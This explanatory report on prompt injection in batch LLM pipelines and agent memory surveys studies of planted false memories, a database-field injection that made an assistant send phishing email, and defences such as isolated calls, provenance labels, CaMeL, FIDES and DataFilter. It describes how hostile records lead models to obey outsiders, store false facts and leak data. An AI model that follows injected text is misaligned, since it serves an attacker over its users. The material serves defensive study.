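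A batch pipeline can lose the source of a claim through its choice of fields. For example, a column for years of experience has no room for "according to the applicant". The software has to record the source when it writes the output because, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out, a later model can't reliably work it out from a prompt that mixes several sources.

### A false memory that waits for a later conversation

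*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to measuring the whole path from an outsider's text to a later decision. In the study, a user asks an assistant about a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. The document contains text meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories, of which 500 were meant to influence later answers (a preference for a brand, for example) and 200 to influence an agent's actions (such as where it uploads files). They then started a new conversation without the document and tested whether the system retrieved the memory and whether the memory affected the assistant's behaviour.

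The experiments used two methods of storing memories. In one, the assistant saved them itself. In the other, a second model, the *memory manager*, read only the user's question and the assistant's reply, and extracted facts to keep. Because the manager didn't read the document, the false memory could reach the store only if the assistant first included it in its reply. The second method more closely resembles a batch pipeline in which one step reads only the output of another.

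These are the results for the 200 memories aimed at actions. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Stored by the assistant | Stored by the manager | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
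| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Multiplying the last three columns gives an overall rate of about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 63% for the other models. These rates are rough because the researchers measured storage and later use on different samples. For unrelated requests, the system retrieved the memory 13% to 18% of the time, and the models acted on a retrieved memory in 6% to 17% of cases.

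The memories aimed at answers followed a similar pattern. The manager stored between 13.6% and 86.4% of them, the system retrieved 90% to 95% for related requests, and they then influenced 42% to 85% of the conversations.

A computer search had tuned the attack text. A simpler attack, which put the false memory into a fake user review, got past the manager in at most 5.4% of cases, so an ordinary customer would probably succeed much less often than the table suggests.

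When five inexpensive managers were given the same replies, the share of false memories stored ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the manager used in the main tests. The researchers conclude that the manager matters more than the assistant, but this holds only if the assistant Claude Sonnet 4.6 is excluded, because its replies led to far fewer false memories than those of the other assistants. Still, an operator who tests only the first model in a pipeline could miss a large part of the risk.

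*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested newer models in November with simple, untuned texts. Across 60 simulated sessions of office work, the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action was 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 41% for GPT-6 Luna, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% for the older Llama 4 Maverick. Using a newer model therefore does not rule the problem out.

### How a result table differs from agent memory

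Agent memory and a pipeline's result table both contain model-written text that later steps read without the original source text. But the rates above don't apply directly to both, because data gets in and out of them differently.

A pipeline writes a result for every record, so a hostile record only has to change what the model writes. An assistant with memory may save nothing from a document, so a hostile document also has to get the assistant to save something.

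A stored injection is also more certain to be read in a job that processes a whole column than in an agent that has to search its memory. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that memory an agent loads automatically reached the model every time, while memory it had to search for did so only about half the time. The job resembles the first case. Harmless entries can also weaken an injection in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single hostile passage through five memory systems, and filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations beforehand reduced the passage's effect to at most 5.3% of later tasks. Harmless entries don't crowd out a hostile one in a result table, because each record has its own row.

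The table has an advantage over a memory because its contents are more limited. A memory can be a general rule that affects every later task, whereas a ticket's label can take only a few values and normally concerns one ticket. This advantage shrinks if the column holds free text or a later step combines many rows.

### A customer's note that turned into an internal email

Trend Micro demonstrated how text stored in a company's own database can affect a model that later reads it. Its researchers built an assistant called Pandora, which answers employees' questions about a sample database of customers and purchases. One model call turns the employee's question into a database query. The database runs the query, and another model call summarises the result.

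In the demonstration, a customer service employee asks an assistant for a customer's purchase record. The record contains an injection in a field that the customer filled in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. The assistant then writes an email that looks like a security notice from the company's IT department and contains a disguised link, instead of summarising the purchases. Because the assistant can send email, the message goes out to other staff.

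The employee's question was harmless and the query was correct. The summarising call received the customer's words as part of a database result, alongside prices and dates. Trend Micro gives no success rates, and the injected text relied on a crude, well-known phrase that many current models would probably resist. The demonstration also required an assistant with permission to send email, which a summariser rarely needs.

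In a second scenario, a search cache saves the title and content of an outsider's entry and returns them when somebody later searches for a similar title. The attacker's text can therefore reach many users, and deleting the original entry might not help if the cached copy remains.

### The chain of probabilities

For a record that contains hostile text, let *E* mean that the altered content survives extraction, *S* that the pipeline stores it, *R* that a later step reads it, and *D* that it changes a decision. Then

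P(changed decision) = P(*E*) × P(*S* | *E*) × P(*R* | *E*, *S*) × P(*D* | *E*, *S*, *R*)

Each probability applies only to cases that got through the previous stages. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured a shorter chain this way. Planted content stayed in an agent's memory in 84.2% of cases, and 59.6% of those led to the intended harm. Multiplying the two rates gives 50.2%, which matches the reported overall rate of 50.3% apart from rounding.

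Multiplying rates that were averaged separately gives a less reliable estimate of the overall rate. Xie and colleagues report averages of 77.4% for writing, 86.3% for reading and 64.6% for acting, which multiply to about 43%, close to the overall rate of 41.9% that they measured. The gap could be much larger if someone combined a storage rate from one study with a decision rate from another.

The next table follows a million records through the chain. All the rates are illustrative.

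| Stage | Illustrative rate | Records remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Processed in a year | – | 1,000,000 |
| Contain hostile text | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Altered content survives extraction | 30% | 300 |
| The pipeline stores it | 95% | 285 |
| A later step reads it | 80% | 228 |
| It changes a decision | 25% | 57 |

About one record in 17,500 changes a decision, so a spot check of a few hundred records would almost certainly find none of them. But some outputs affect more than one decision. If each of the 228 values is a customer risk score that staff consult ten times, and each use has the same 25% chance of changing a decision, the number of changed decisions rises to 570.

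The actual number could be far from this average because attackers copy one another, as apparently happened with some of the manuscripts. If all 1,000 hostile records contained the same text, the model might resist nearly all of them until an update, then follow nearly all of them.

Halving any of the rates halves the result. In a pipeline that stores and reads everything, the two middle rates are close to 100% by design, so an operator has more room to reduce the first and the last. Checking a stored value against another source can reduce the last. When Kwon gave three models a staff directory that contradicted the false memory, they no longer wrongly approved any requests. But the directory was always right in that test, and a second source doesn't help if the same outsider supplied it.

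### A wrong number carries no instruction

A stored summary can pass an instruction on to the next model. This is a second-order injection, like the ServiceNow ticket. The effect may be hard to notice. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent saves an instruction from an imported note as a default rule. It later completes an expense summary as requested, but names the wrong company as the recipient.

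Limiting a field to fixed values keeps an injected instruction from reaching later steps, because a label or number can't contain one. The value can still be false, though, and later steps may accept a false value more readily than an instruction. In tests by Xie and colleagues, attacks that planted false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for planted actions and 6.8% for planted preferences. The attacker gave the text to the agent directly in those tests, so the rates for stored records could differ.

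Totals are vulnerable to deliberate errors because these all push the count in the same direction. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 tickets into urgent and not urgent, and makes 500 accidental mistakes that are equally likely to go either way. These largely cancel out, so the urgent total is typically wrong by about √500, or 22 tickets. If 100 customers deliberately get their tickets wrongly marked as urgent, the total rises by 100, more than four times the typical error from the 500 accidental mistakes.

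Rankings can change with even fewer errors. If a product has 200 reviews and a model scores five one-star reviews as five stars, the average rises by 5 × 4 / 200, or 0.1 stars. That is enough to overtake a competitor that was 0.05 stars ahead.

An error lasts longer if it enters training data. An organisation may use a large model's labels to train a cheaper classifier, which can learn to associate a wrong label with features of the hostile records. Deleting those records later doesn't change the trained classifier. The memory studies count changed answers and actions, so they don't measure how much such errors distort totals or trained models in practice.

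### Finding and reprocessing what a bad record affected

If somebody discovers a hostile ticket three months after the pipeline read it, the operator can easily correct its label, but also has to find everything that used the label or the summary. Whether the operator can find them all depends on what the pipeline recorded at the time.

| Information to keep with each output | How it helps later |
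|---|---|
| The source record's identifier and its exact text at the time | Finds outputs that used the record, even if somebody has since edited it |
| Identifiers of other records in the same call | Finds outputs that the record could have influenced through batch prompting |
| Model version and prompt version | Allows a comparable rerun and identifies other outputs with the same weakness |
| The model's full reply | Preserves signs of injection that the parser discarded |
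| Identifiers of earlier outputs used as input | Leads to later summaries, scores and decisions |

With these links, the operator can search mechanically. The operator first lists every output from a call that included the bad record, then adds every output from a call that included a listed output, and repeats the second step until the list stops growing.

Motwani measured how much the source information helps. At the end of each simulation, the software withdrew every document that contained a planted item, along with any notes linked to it. None of the saved items remained when the notes recorded a source, compared with 67% to 93%, depending on the model, when they didn't. The test didn't measure how many legitimate notes were also removed, but some probably were, because notes from the same session shared a source.

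Deleting only the first bad entry is not enough, because Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote new entries based on it. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved any of the hostile text retrieved at least one of these new entries, even though nobody had tuned the text.

Asking a model to clean up poisoned records is also risky. When Chen and colleagues had agents repair their own poisoned memory, only 56.1% of attempts both removed the hostile content and kept every legitimate entry that the test required. Searching by recorded identifiers doesn't depend on a model recognising hostile content.

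The search can list outputs that the ticket did not affect. If the ticket was one of 10,000 behind a monthly report, the search lists the report and everything based on it, even though one ticket may have changed nothing. As with a suspect review, the operator can rerun the report several times with and without the ticket, and trace the outputs based on it only if the result changes.

The operator has to remove or isolate the hostile text before reprocessing. The model calls cost little; at the prices in the earlier example, the input for relabelling all 25 reviews from a shared call, one at a time, would cost about six cents. A classifier trained on the bad labels needs retraining without them, which costs more.

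A rerun corrects the table but not the decisions that people or software already made from it. If the new labels overwrite the old ones, nobody can tell which decisions relied on the wrong values. If the operator saves each rerun as a new version and records which version each decision used, they can list the refunds, rejections and approvals to review.

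## Pipeline designs that limit what one record can change

Besides using logs to repair the damage after a hostile record gets through, an operator can design the pipeline to limit that damage even if the model obeys every instruction in the record. The main proposal for such designs is *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues published in June 2025. They doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with the current kind of language model, so they describe narrower systems whose safety doesn't depend on the model resisting an attack.

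"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" sets out the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its surroundings. The model therefore can't have tools that change or leak data. Its output also must not continue the attack, for example through a link that leaks information or a sentence that misleads the next model.

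### The map-reduce and dual-model patterns

In the map step of the *map-reduce pattern*, software makes a separate model call for each record, containing only the operator's task and that record. The model has no tools, and software rejects any reply that doesn't fit a format the operator chose, such as yes or no. In the reduce step, ordinary code counts or averages the accepted replies, or another model combines them. That model may have tools because no outsider's text reaches it.

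In one example, an assistant finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call for each file returns only whether the file is an invoice, so a hostile file can at most be wrongly counted as one. Another model then writes and sends the email, which is safe only if that model attaches the files without reading them. It should also refer to the files by number, since an outsider may have chosen their names.

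The *dual-model pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A *privileged model* plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text. When such text must be read, the privileged model has a quarantined model read it, and ordinary software stores the output under a name. The privileged model can use that name, for instance as the address of an email, without receiving the output itself. The software replaces the name with the output only when the tool runs.

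Most batch pipelines don't need a model to plan, because a developer has already written the script that processes each record. This is close to the *code-then-execute* pattern, where a model writes the script before it sees any untrusted data. A *plan-then-execute* system sets only its list of actions in advance, so a record may still change an action's contents, such as the body of an email.

The remaining two patterns also resemble familiar pipeline steps. In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, as a ticket router does. A hostile ticket can trigger any action on the list, so the list should contain only actions the operator would let any customer trigger. *Context minimisation* removes the original text before the next step, so a model drafting a reply might see the label "late parcel" but not the complaint.

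### A résumé screener, step by step

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rebuild a résumé screener that ranks candidates, compares them and answers a recruiter's questions.

| Design | What the model reads | What an injected résumé can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | The recruiter's request, the job requirements and every résumé | Change its own rank, other candidates' ranks and the rest of the answer |
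| Similarity search | The request and the requirements, from which it writes search queries | Rise in the results by resembling the advertisement |
| Similarity search with a summary | The same, then the full text of the top résumés | Reach the top, then alter the summary of all the finalists |
| One call per résumé | One résumé at a time, returning fixed fields or scores | Misstate its own fields or scores |
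| Fixed sentence with gaps | One résumé at a time, returning values for the gaps | Put false values about itself into the sentence |

The search version keeps résumés away from the model, so instructions hidden in them can't affect it. But it does little against the hidden keywords that applicants mostly use, because a similarity search ranks résumés higher when they contain skills copied from the advertisement.

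A model first turns the job requirements into criteria, such as years of experience or a degree. It then scores each résumé in a separate call, and ordinary code sorts the scores. Applicants who inject text can't change anyone else's score, so *m* of them can push at most *m* honest applicants off the shortlist. A prompt shared by all the résumés has no such limit, because an instruction in one résumé can make the model reject everyone who worked for a particular company.

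Isolation doesn't stop applicants from raising their own scores, which hidden text often did when Mu and colleagues tested one candidate per call.

The last version lets the screener explain a ranking without showing the résumés to the model that writes the explanation. A privileged model sees only the request and the job advertisement. It writes a sentence with gaps, such as one for how many more years of experience the best candidate has than the others, and a small program to calculate that number. Quarantined models extract the years from each résumé. An applicant can still change the number by falsely claiming thirty years of experience, but can't add text to the sentence.

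A recruiter may still mistake the false number for the system's own finding. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing which part of the résumé supports each value. The quarantined model could return that passage's start and end positions as two numbers. Software could then show the recruiter the passage without sending the applicant's text to another model.

### A review summariser, step by step

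The second example is the shopping assistant mentioned earlier, which summarises product reviews. In its simplest design, all the reviews go into one prompt, so any one of them can change the whole summary.

The next design has the model cite a passage from the reviews for every advantage and disadvantage. A shopper can then check that somebody called the toaster easy to clean, but has to count the citations to find out whether one person or fifty said so. The citations also don't show why the model left another product out, so an injected review that discredits a competitor may go unnoticed.

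In the isolated design, a separate model call reads each review and marks which of a few fixed categories apply, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Code adds up the marks and picks the best products. An injected review can cause every category to be marked for its own product, but it can't affect how the model reads any other review. A written summary is still possible if it relies only on the totals.

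### When a false answer is all the attacker needs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the remaining risk in the review summariser because the attacker could get the same result "by simply writing a good review". They make a similar point about a file that passes as an invoice through injection, since a real invoice would pass too. On this view, a design is good enough if an injection achieves no more than an ordinary record could.

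Isolation works well for reviews, because it limits an injected review to the effect of an ordinary dishonest one, which a shop can't prevent anyway. It works less well for résumés, because an injection can give a candidate with two years' experience a score that an honest résumé would earn only with ten. It fails for advertisements and emails, because an injection can get a scam accepted when no honest wording could. A check that handles one advertisement at a time and returns only "approve" or "reject" is fully isolated, but an injection can still make it approve a scam.

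Strictly applied, the principle about consequential actions would also rule out many ordinary pipelines. If the label "refund" triggers an automatic payment, a customer's text can cause that payment even though the model has no tools and can choose from only a few labels. The operator could instead use the label only to route the ticket to a queue, and base the payment on the order record.

### How much a restricted answer can carry

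An operator can calculate how much information an outsider could pass through a restricted field. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the capacity of a noiseless channel as

capacity = log₂ *N* bits

where *N* is the number of different outputs that can actually occur. A ticket classifier with four labels has a capacity of log₂ 4, or two bits. However persuasive or long the ticket is, the next step learns only which of the four labels the model chose.

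The model may also refuse or return something invalid, which is often a fifth possible output and raises the capacity to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This matters if the pipeline treats failures differently, for instance by letting unlabelled emails through.

The capacities of separate fields add up. Four labels, a yes-or-no field for urgency and a score from 1 to 5 allow 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations, or 5.3 bits. A free-text reply has a far larger capacity. Anthropic's ticket template allows 500 tokens, and if each could be any of 100,000, the reply could carry up to

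500 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 8,300 bits

Low capacity doesn't make a field harmless, since a phishing email needs only one bit to get through.

The limit holds only if software enforces it. Many model providers offer *constrained decoding*, which stops the model from producing any token that would break the required format. Where this isn't available, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest checking the reply and repeating the call if it doesn't match the format. Some developers want the database to do part of this work. *Prompt as a Data Type* (2026) describes models that classify tickets row by row inside a database, where the answers often have to be valid labels. It proposes making prompts a data type in the database.

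It also matters who writes the labels. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) found that models treat the descriptions in an output format as further instructions, and that a wrong description can mislead some models even when the prompt is correct. If an operator builds the list of permitted values from product names submitted by sellers, an injection could therefore enter through the format. A model that proposes categories for a toaster should do so before it reads any reviews.

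### One review among 200

When code averages isolated scores, the operator can also calculate the most that any group of reviewers could change. If *k* of *n* reviews come from an attacker and the scores run from *a* to *b*, the average changes by at most

*k*(*b* − *a*)/*n*

On a five-point scale, one review in 200 can move the average by at most 4/200, or 0.02 points, and twenty coordinated reviews can move it by at most 0.4. This bound doesn't depend on the model or on what the reviews contain. By contrast, one tuned review could change the whole summary in the shared prompts used by Wang, Jia and Gong.

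A shift of 0.02 seldom matters, but a shift of 0.4 could easily change which toaster comes first. To cause the larger shift, the attacker needs a tenth of all the reviews, and false reviews that look honest would work just as well. This is the familiar problem of fake reviews, which the shop has to address by checking who can post.

The bound also depends on the range of allowed scores. If the format requires a whole number but sets no maximum, one review scored 10,000 raises the average of 200 reviews by about 50 points.

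A median resists such extreme values, but it gives a weaker guarantee than an average when scores are already limited to a fixed range. If 100 reviewers give one star and 100 give five, the median is three. Changing a single one-star score to a five raises the median to five. Most products don't have such evenly split reviews, so one changed score would not move their median. An average with a fixed range is the better choice for an operator who wants a guarantee for every product.

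### Passing only numbers and choices between models

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested how an agent's work changes when a quarantined model can pass the agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They also kept lists of these values short, because an attacker could spell out a message in a long one.

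The researchers built three agents, each in an ordinary and a protected version. In the protected shopping agent, a quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The protected calendar agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's email.

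The bug-fixing agent, which had the hardest task, has a quarantined part that reads the bug report and passes on the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the numbers of suspicious files and lines. This part is not strictly quarantined because it can run commands, but it runs them in its own copy of the code. The protection depends on the copies being truly separate, which Cline's sorting and publishing jobs were not.

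| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, though the shopping agent already did so badly that a small loss would be hard to notice. Performance on bug fixing fell by 23.3 percentage points, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the detail that bug reports contain in ordinary language. Sorting bug reports requires much less of that detail, so the loss would probably be smaller.

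The zeros show that the instructions no longer caused the unwanted action, such as creating an extra file, but a hostile record may still have had some influence. The shopping attack told the agent to leave the page and wasn't designed to get a bad score from the quarantined model. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop false information and that the bug-fixing format needed considerable testing before it worked well.

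### A summary that turns back into an instruction

Operators often want free text as well as labels and numbers, such as a short summary of each applicant. Free text can pass an instruction on to the next model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that this can happen even when each model in the chain has its own protection.

The researchers used three agents: one to read a database of job applicants, one to send notifications, and a coordinator to assign tasks to the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had put an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

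The first two steps went as planned because neither the database agent's planning model nor the coordinator's saw the text. A quarantined model then wrote the summary, and the coordinator's program pasted that summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats any request from the coordinator as coming from its user, so it read the planted instruction in the summary as part of its task and added an email to the outside address.

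The same can happen in a pipeline without agents if one job stores a free-text summary and another pastes it into a prompt. Asking the first model to leave out instructions doesn't help much, since the applicant's text can influence that model too. The summary is safer if only a person reads it, but the false password warning in Gemini's summaries shows that a summary can mislead people too.

The fix was to give each request two parts. One contains the coordinator's own words, and the other contains named values that the receiving agent's planning model can use but not read. Software rejects any request that puts outside data into the first part.

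### Labels that travel with the data

The fix works because the software tracks which values came from outside, using *provenance labels*. A provenance label stays with a piece of data and records where it came from or whether an outsider could have influenced it. *Information-flow control* is the older security method of passing such labels through every calculation and checking them before an action. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes labeling the data, passing the labels on, and checking them before each tool call.

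CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, combine these labels with the dual-model pattern. In CaMeL, the privileged model reads the user's request and writes a Python program before it sees any data. A special interpreter runs the program, sends outside text to a quarantined model and tracks which values depend on which. Outside data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. The operator can also set rules for the data, such as keeping private addresses out of emails to strangers.

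*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, which gives every value two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all of its sources may read it. FIDES plans as it goes, replacing untrusted values with names to hide them. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against the operator's rules.

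The second label would have helped against the ServiceNow attack. The ordinary user who could open the new ticket was not allowed to read the restricted one, so a rule on readers would have blocked the copying even if the agents treated the instruction as legitimate.

FIDES also takes a value's type into account. A yes-or-no answer that a quarantined model extracts from an email is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information, so the operator can allow an action to depend on it. Batch pipelines need such exceptions because an average of 200 reviews would otherwise stay untrusted, along with every report that used it. An operator might allow that average to appear on a product page but not to set a supplier's payment.

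### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, then the number of injections that succeeded in separate runs with attacks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
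|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four areas, task success fell from 84.3% for the ordinary agent to 50.0% for FIDES with checks. Hiding text without checking labels lowered success by 23.7 points and still let 21 injections through, because the agent could view the hidden text. The paper's introduction gives a 6.3% drop for hiding text, which doesn't match these figures.

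Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a system that doesn't follow instructions from untrusted files has to fail those tasks. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The tests left out the restricted output types, so they don't measure how well the one-bit exception works.

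Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, each shared among several agents, and measured an average loss of 21.6 points. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average. The researchers had set no rules for the data, so the loss comes from the fixed program alone. Most failures occurred because an agent needed another step after seeing a result, but its program didn't include one. In others, an agent returned data for a neighbouring machine or period, and the program used the data as if it were correct.

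Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both designs on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the two-part requests cut it to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but the researchers warn that its result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since attackers in a large public competition defeated every leading model.

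CaMeL also takes more time and computing. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL averaged 165 seconds per task with a Gemini model, compared with 11 without protection, and 105 seconds with a Llama model, compared with 14. In the tests of small models in *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, over three times as many as an unprotected agent, and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. *CapLite*'s own method let through none and used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent. Three less strict defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack than that method but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

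These drawbacks would probably be smaller in a batch pipeline. An assistant needs a new plan for each request, whereas a pipeline runs the same script on every record, and its developer can test that script in advance. A job that assigns one of four labels also rarely needs an unforeseen step. But none of these studies measured a large labelling job, so the actual size of the drawbacks there is unknown.

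The labels aren't perfect either. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which branch the program takes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that most systems of this kind tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run. That leak is negligible for an assistant with one user, but a pipeline that starts a new run for each of 50,000 records could leak 50,000 bits.

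### Provenance labels in released software

The public examples so far come from software for agents rather than record pipelines. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows FIDES in an agent that sorts bug reports. In the example, a hostile report causes the agent to read a file of secrets. FIDES labels the contents private and blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment.

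The developer has to label each data source, and the software treats an unlabelled source as trusted and public. A forgotten label therefore removes the protection without any warning. Microsoft is asking users whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer for a company whose databases contain a lot of text written by customers.

The company advises against using FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst result is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That is reasonable for a chat assistant, but in a batch pipeline, a later step can act on the wrong answer.

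Microsoft also worked with GitHub on labels for the server through which agents read GitHub data. The server labels content from public repositories untrusted and content from private repositories trusted. This is a sensible starting point for code but would be a poor rule for stored records. A sales database is private, yet anyone can write to it through a web form, as Noma did at Salesforce. The label for such records should depend on who could have written the text, not on where the company keeps it.

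### Lost flexibility

Isolated calls prevent the model from comparing records. If two candidates get the same score, the model can't see an important difference between them that a recruiter could notice by reading their résumés together. Coarse scores also make ties common. If a model scores 300 applicants from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, at least 28 of them must share a score, and a shortlist of ten may depend on how the software breaks ties. Finer scores or more criteria help. Putting the finalists in one prompt allows comparison, but it also lets text in one résumé affect how the model judges the others.

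*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that the design patterns force developers to predict all the data that future tasks will need. It proposes instead that the database track where values come from and keep unsanitised text out of prompts. *The LLMbda Calculus* similarly describes architectures with a built-in split between two models as rigid. Both objections are stronger for assistants than for batch jobs, where the developer normally knows which fields the task needs. A rule against unsanitised text in prompts would also stop a ticket classifier from working unless the quarantined model were exempt.

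### The cost of separate calls

Isolating each record in its own call rules out the savings from batch prompting. According to *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026), database systems that run language models on their rows put several rows into each call, so an operator may be combining records in one prompt without having chosen to.

Even processing one row per call may not isolate the records. In one of the paper's examples, each row combines three research papers linked by citations, so it contains text by three sets of authors. An operator who wants to isolate the records has to run the model on each one before combining the tables.

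The extra cost of separate calls depends on how often the result changes. With the 2,300-token instructions and 50-token reviews from the earlier price example, summarizing 200 reviews once takes 12,300 input tokens in one shared call and 470,000 in separate calls, or 38 times as many. But the pipeline can store the separate results. When the next review arrives, the shared design must process all 201 reviews again, which takes 12,350 tokens, while the isolated design processes only the new one, which takes 2,350. If the summary changes with every review, separate calls are cheaper in the long run, and reusing the cached instructions lowers their cost further.

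### Categories fixed in advance

A fixed list of categories omits anything its author didn't anticipate. If the categories for toasters are price, ease of use and appearance, none of them covers a report that one caught fire. The isolated summariser would count that review only as a low score among 200, lowering the average by at most 0.02 points. A summariser using a shared prompt, despite that design's weaknesses, would probably have mentioned the fire.

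Adding an "other" value to the list partly solves this problem. The value carries no free text, so it can't pass on an instruction, and the operator can have a person read the original reviews that receive it. But an outsider who wants to hide a genuine safety report could submit hundreds of odd reviews that end up in the same queue. A separate label for safety problems reduces that risk, but the operator has to anticipate the need for it before a safety problem occurs.

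## Input filters, injection-resistant models and human review

A model that reads each advertisement in its own call can still approve a scam. To make that less likely, an operator can remove injected text before the model reads it, use a model trained to ignore it, or have people check the results. These defences reduce the number of wrong outputs, but unlike a fixed range of scores, they don't limit the damage when they fail.

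### How DataFilter cleans a record

A detector flags a suspicious record for the operator to deal with, while a filter removes the suspicious passage so that the pipeline can continue with the rest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that takes the operator's task and the record, then rewrites the record without the injected instructions. The main model reads only the cleaned copy, so the method also works with commercial models that the operator can't retrain.

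The filter needs the task as input because many instructions in records are harmless. An early version without this input stopped every attack in the AgentDojo office simulations, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, useful or not.

To train the filter, the researchers started with about 19,000 examples from a public collection, each with a task and some harmless data. For these clean examples, the correct output was the data unchanged. They also made three altered copies of each example, each with a request from another example inserted in a different well-known attack style. For the altered copies, the correct output was the data without the insertion. The insertion was at a random point in the text in three fifths of the altered copies and at the start or end in the rest.

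The researchers also cut off the end of the data in some altered copies, because early versions of the filter sometimes completed a text instead of copying it. In a résumé, an invented ending could add a job the applicant never had.

The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each test, with and without the filter. SEP is the test by Zverev and colleagues that puts a stray request into the data. The other two tests count unwanted tool calls by agents.

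| Test | Main model | No filter | With DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four attacks | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| InjecAgent, two attacks | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| SEP, six attacks | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 3.4% |
| SEP, six attacks | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 4.6% |

The filter seems to remove little useful content. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 79.4% of the AgentDojo tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. It completed only 36.6% with DataSentinel, the detector that flagged nearly every honest résumé.

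The filter added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to each AgentDojo task. Its share of the cost could be higher in a labelling job, where the main model writes one word but the filter writes out the whole record.

### Requests that belong in a record, and facts that are false

Support tickets are harder to filter than these benchmarks because they consist largely of requests. DataFilter's standing instructions are to delete commands, requests and questions, and to keep content relevant to the task. A ticket classifier needs a customer's refund request to label the ticket correctly, so a filter that deletes the request causes the kind of error it is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues measured lost content on simulated office work and general questions, and their average loss of about 1% may not hold for tickets. An operator can check by labelling a few hundred genuine tickets with and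 without the filter.

DataFilter also works poorly when the operator's prompt is very long. Many classification prompts contain definitions and worked examples, so the developer would have to write a short version of the task for the filter. Records with several fields are easier to handle because the software can filter each field separately and then reassemble the record, which keeps its structure intact.

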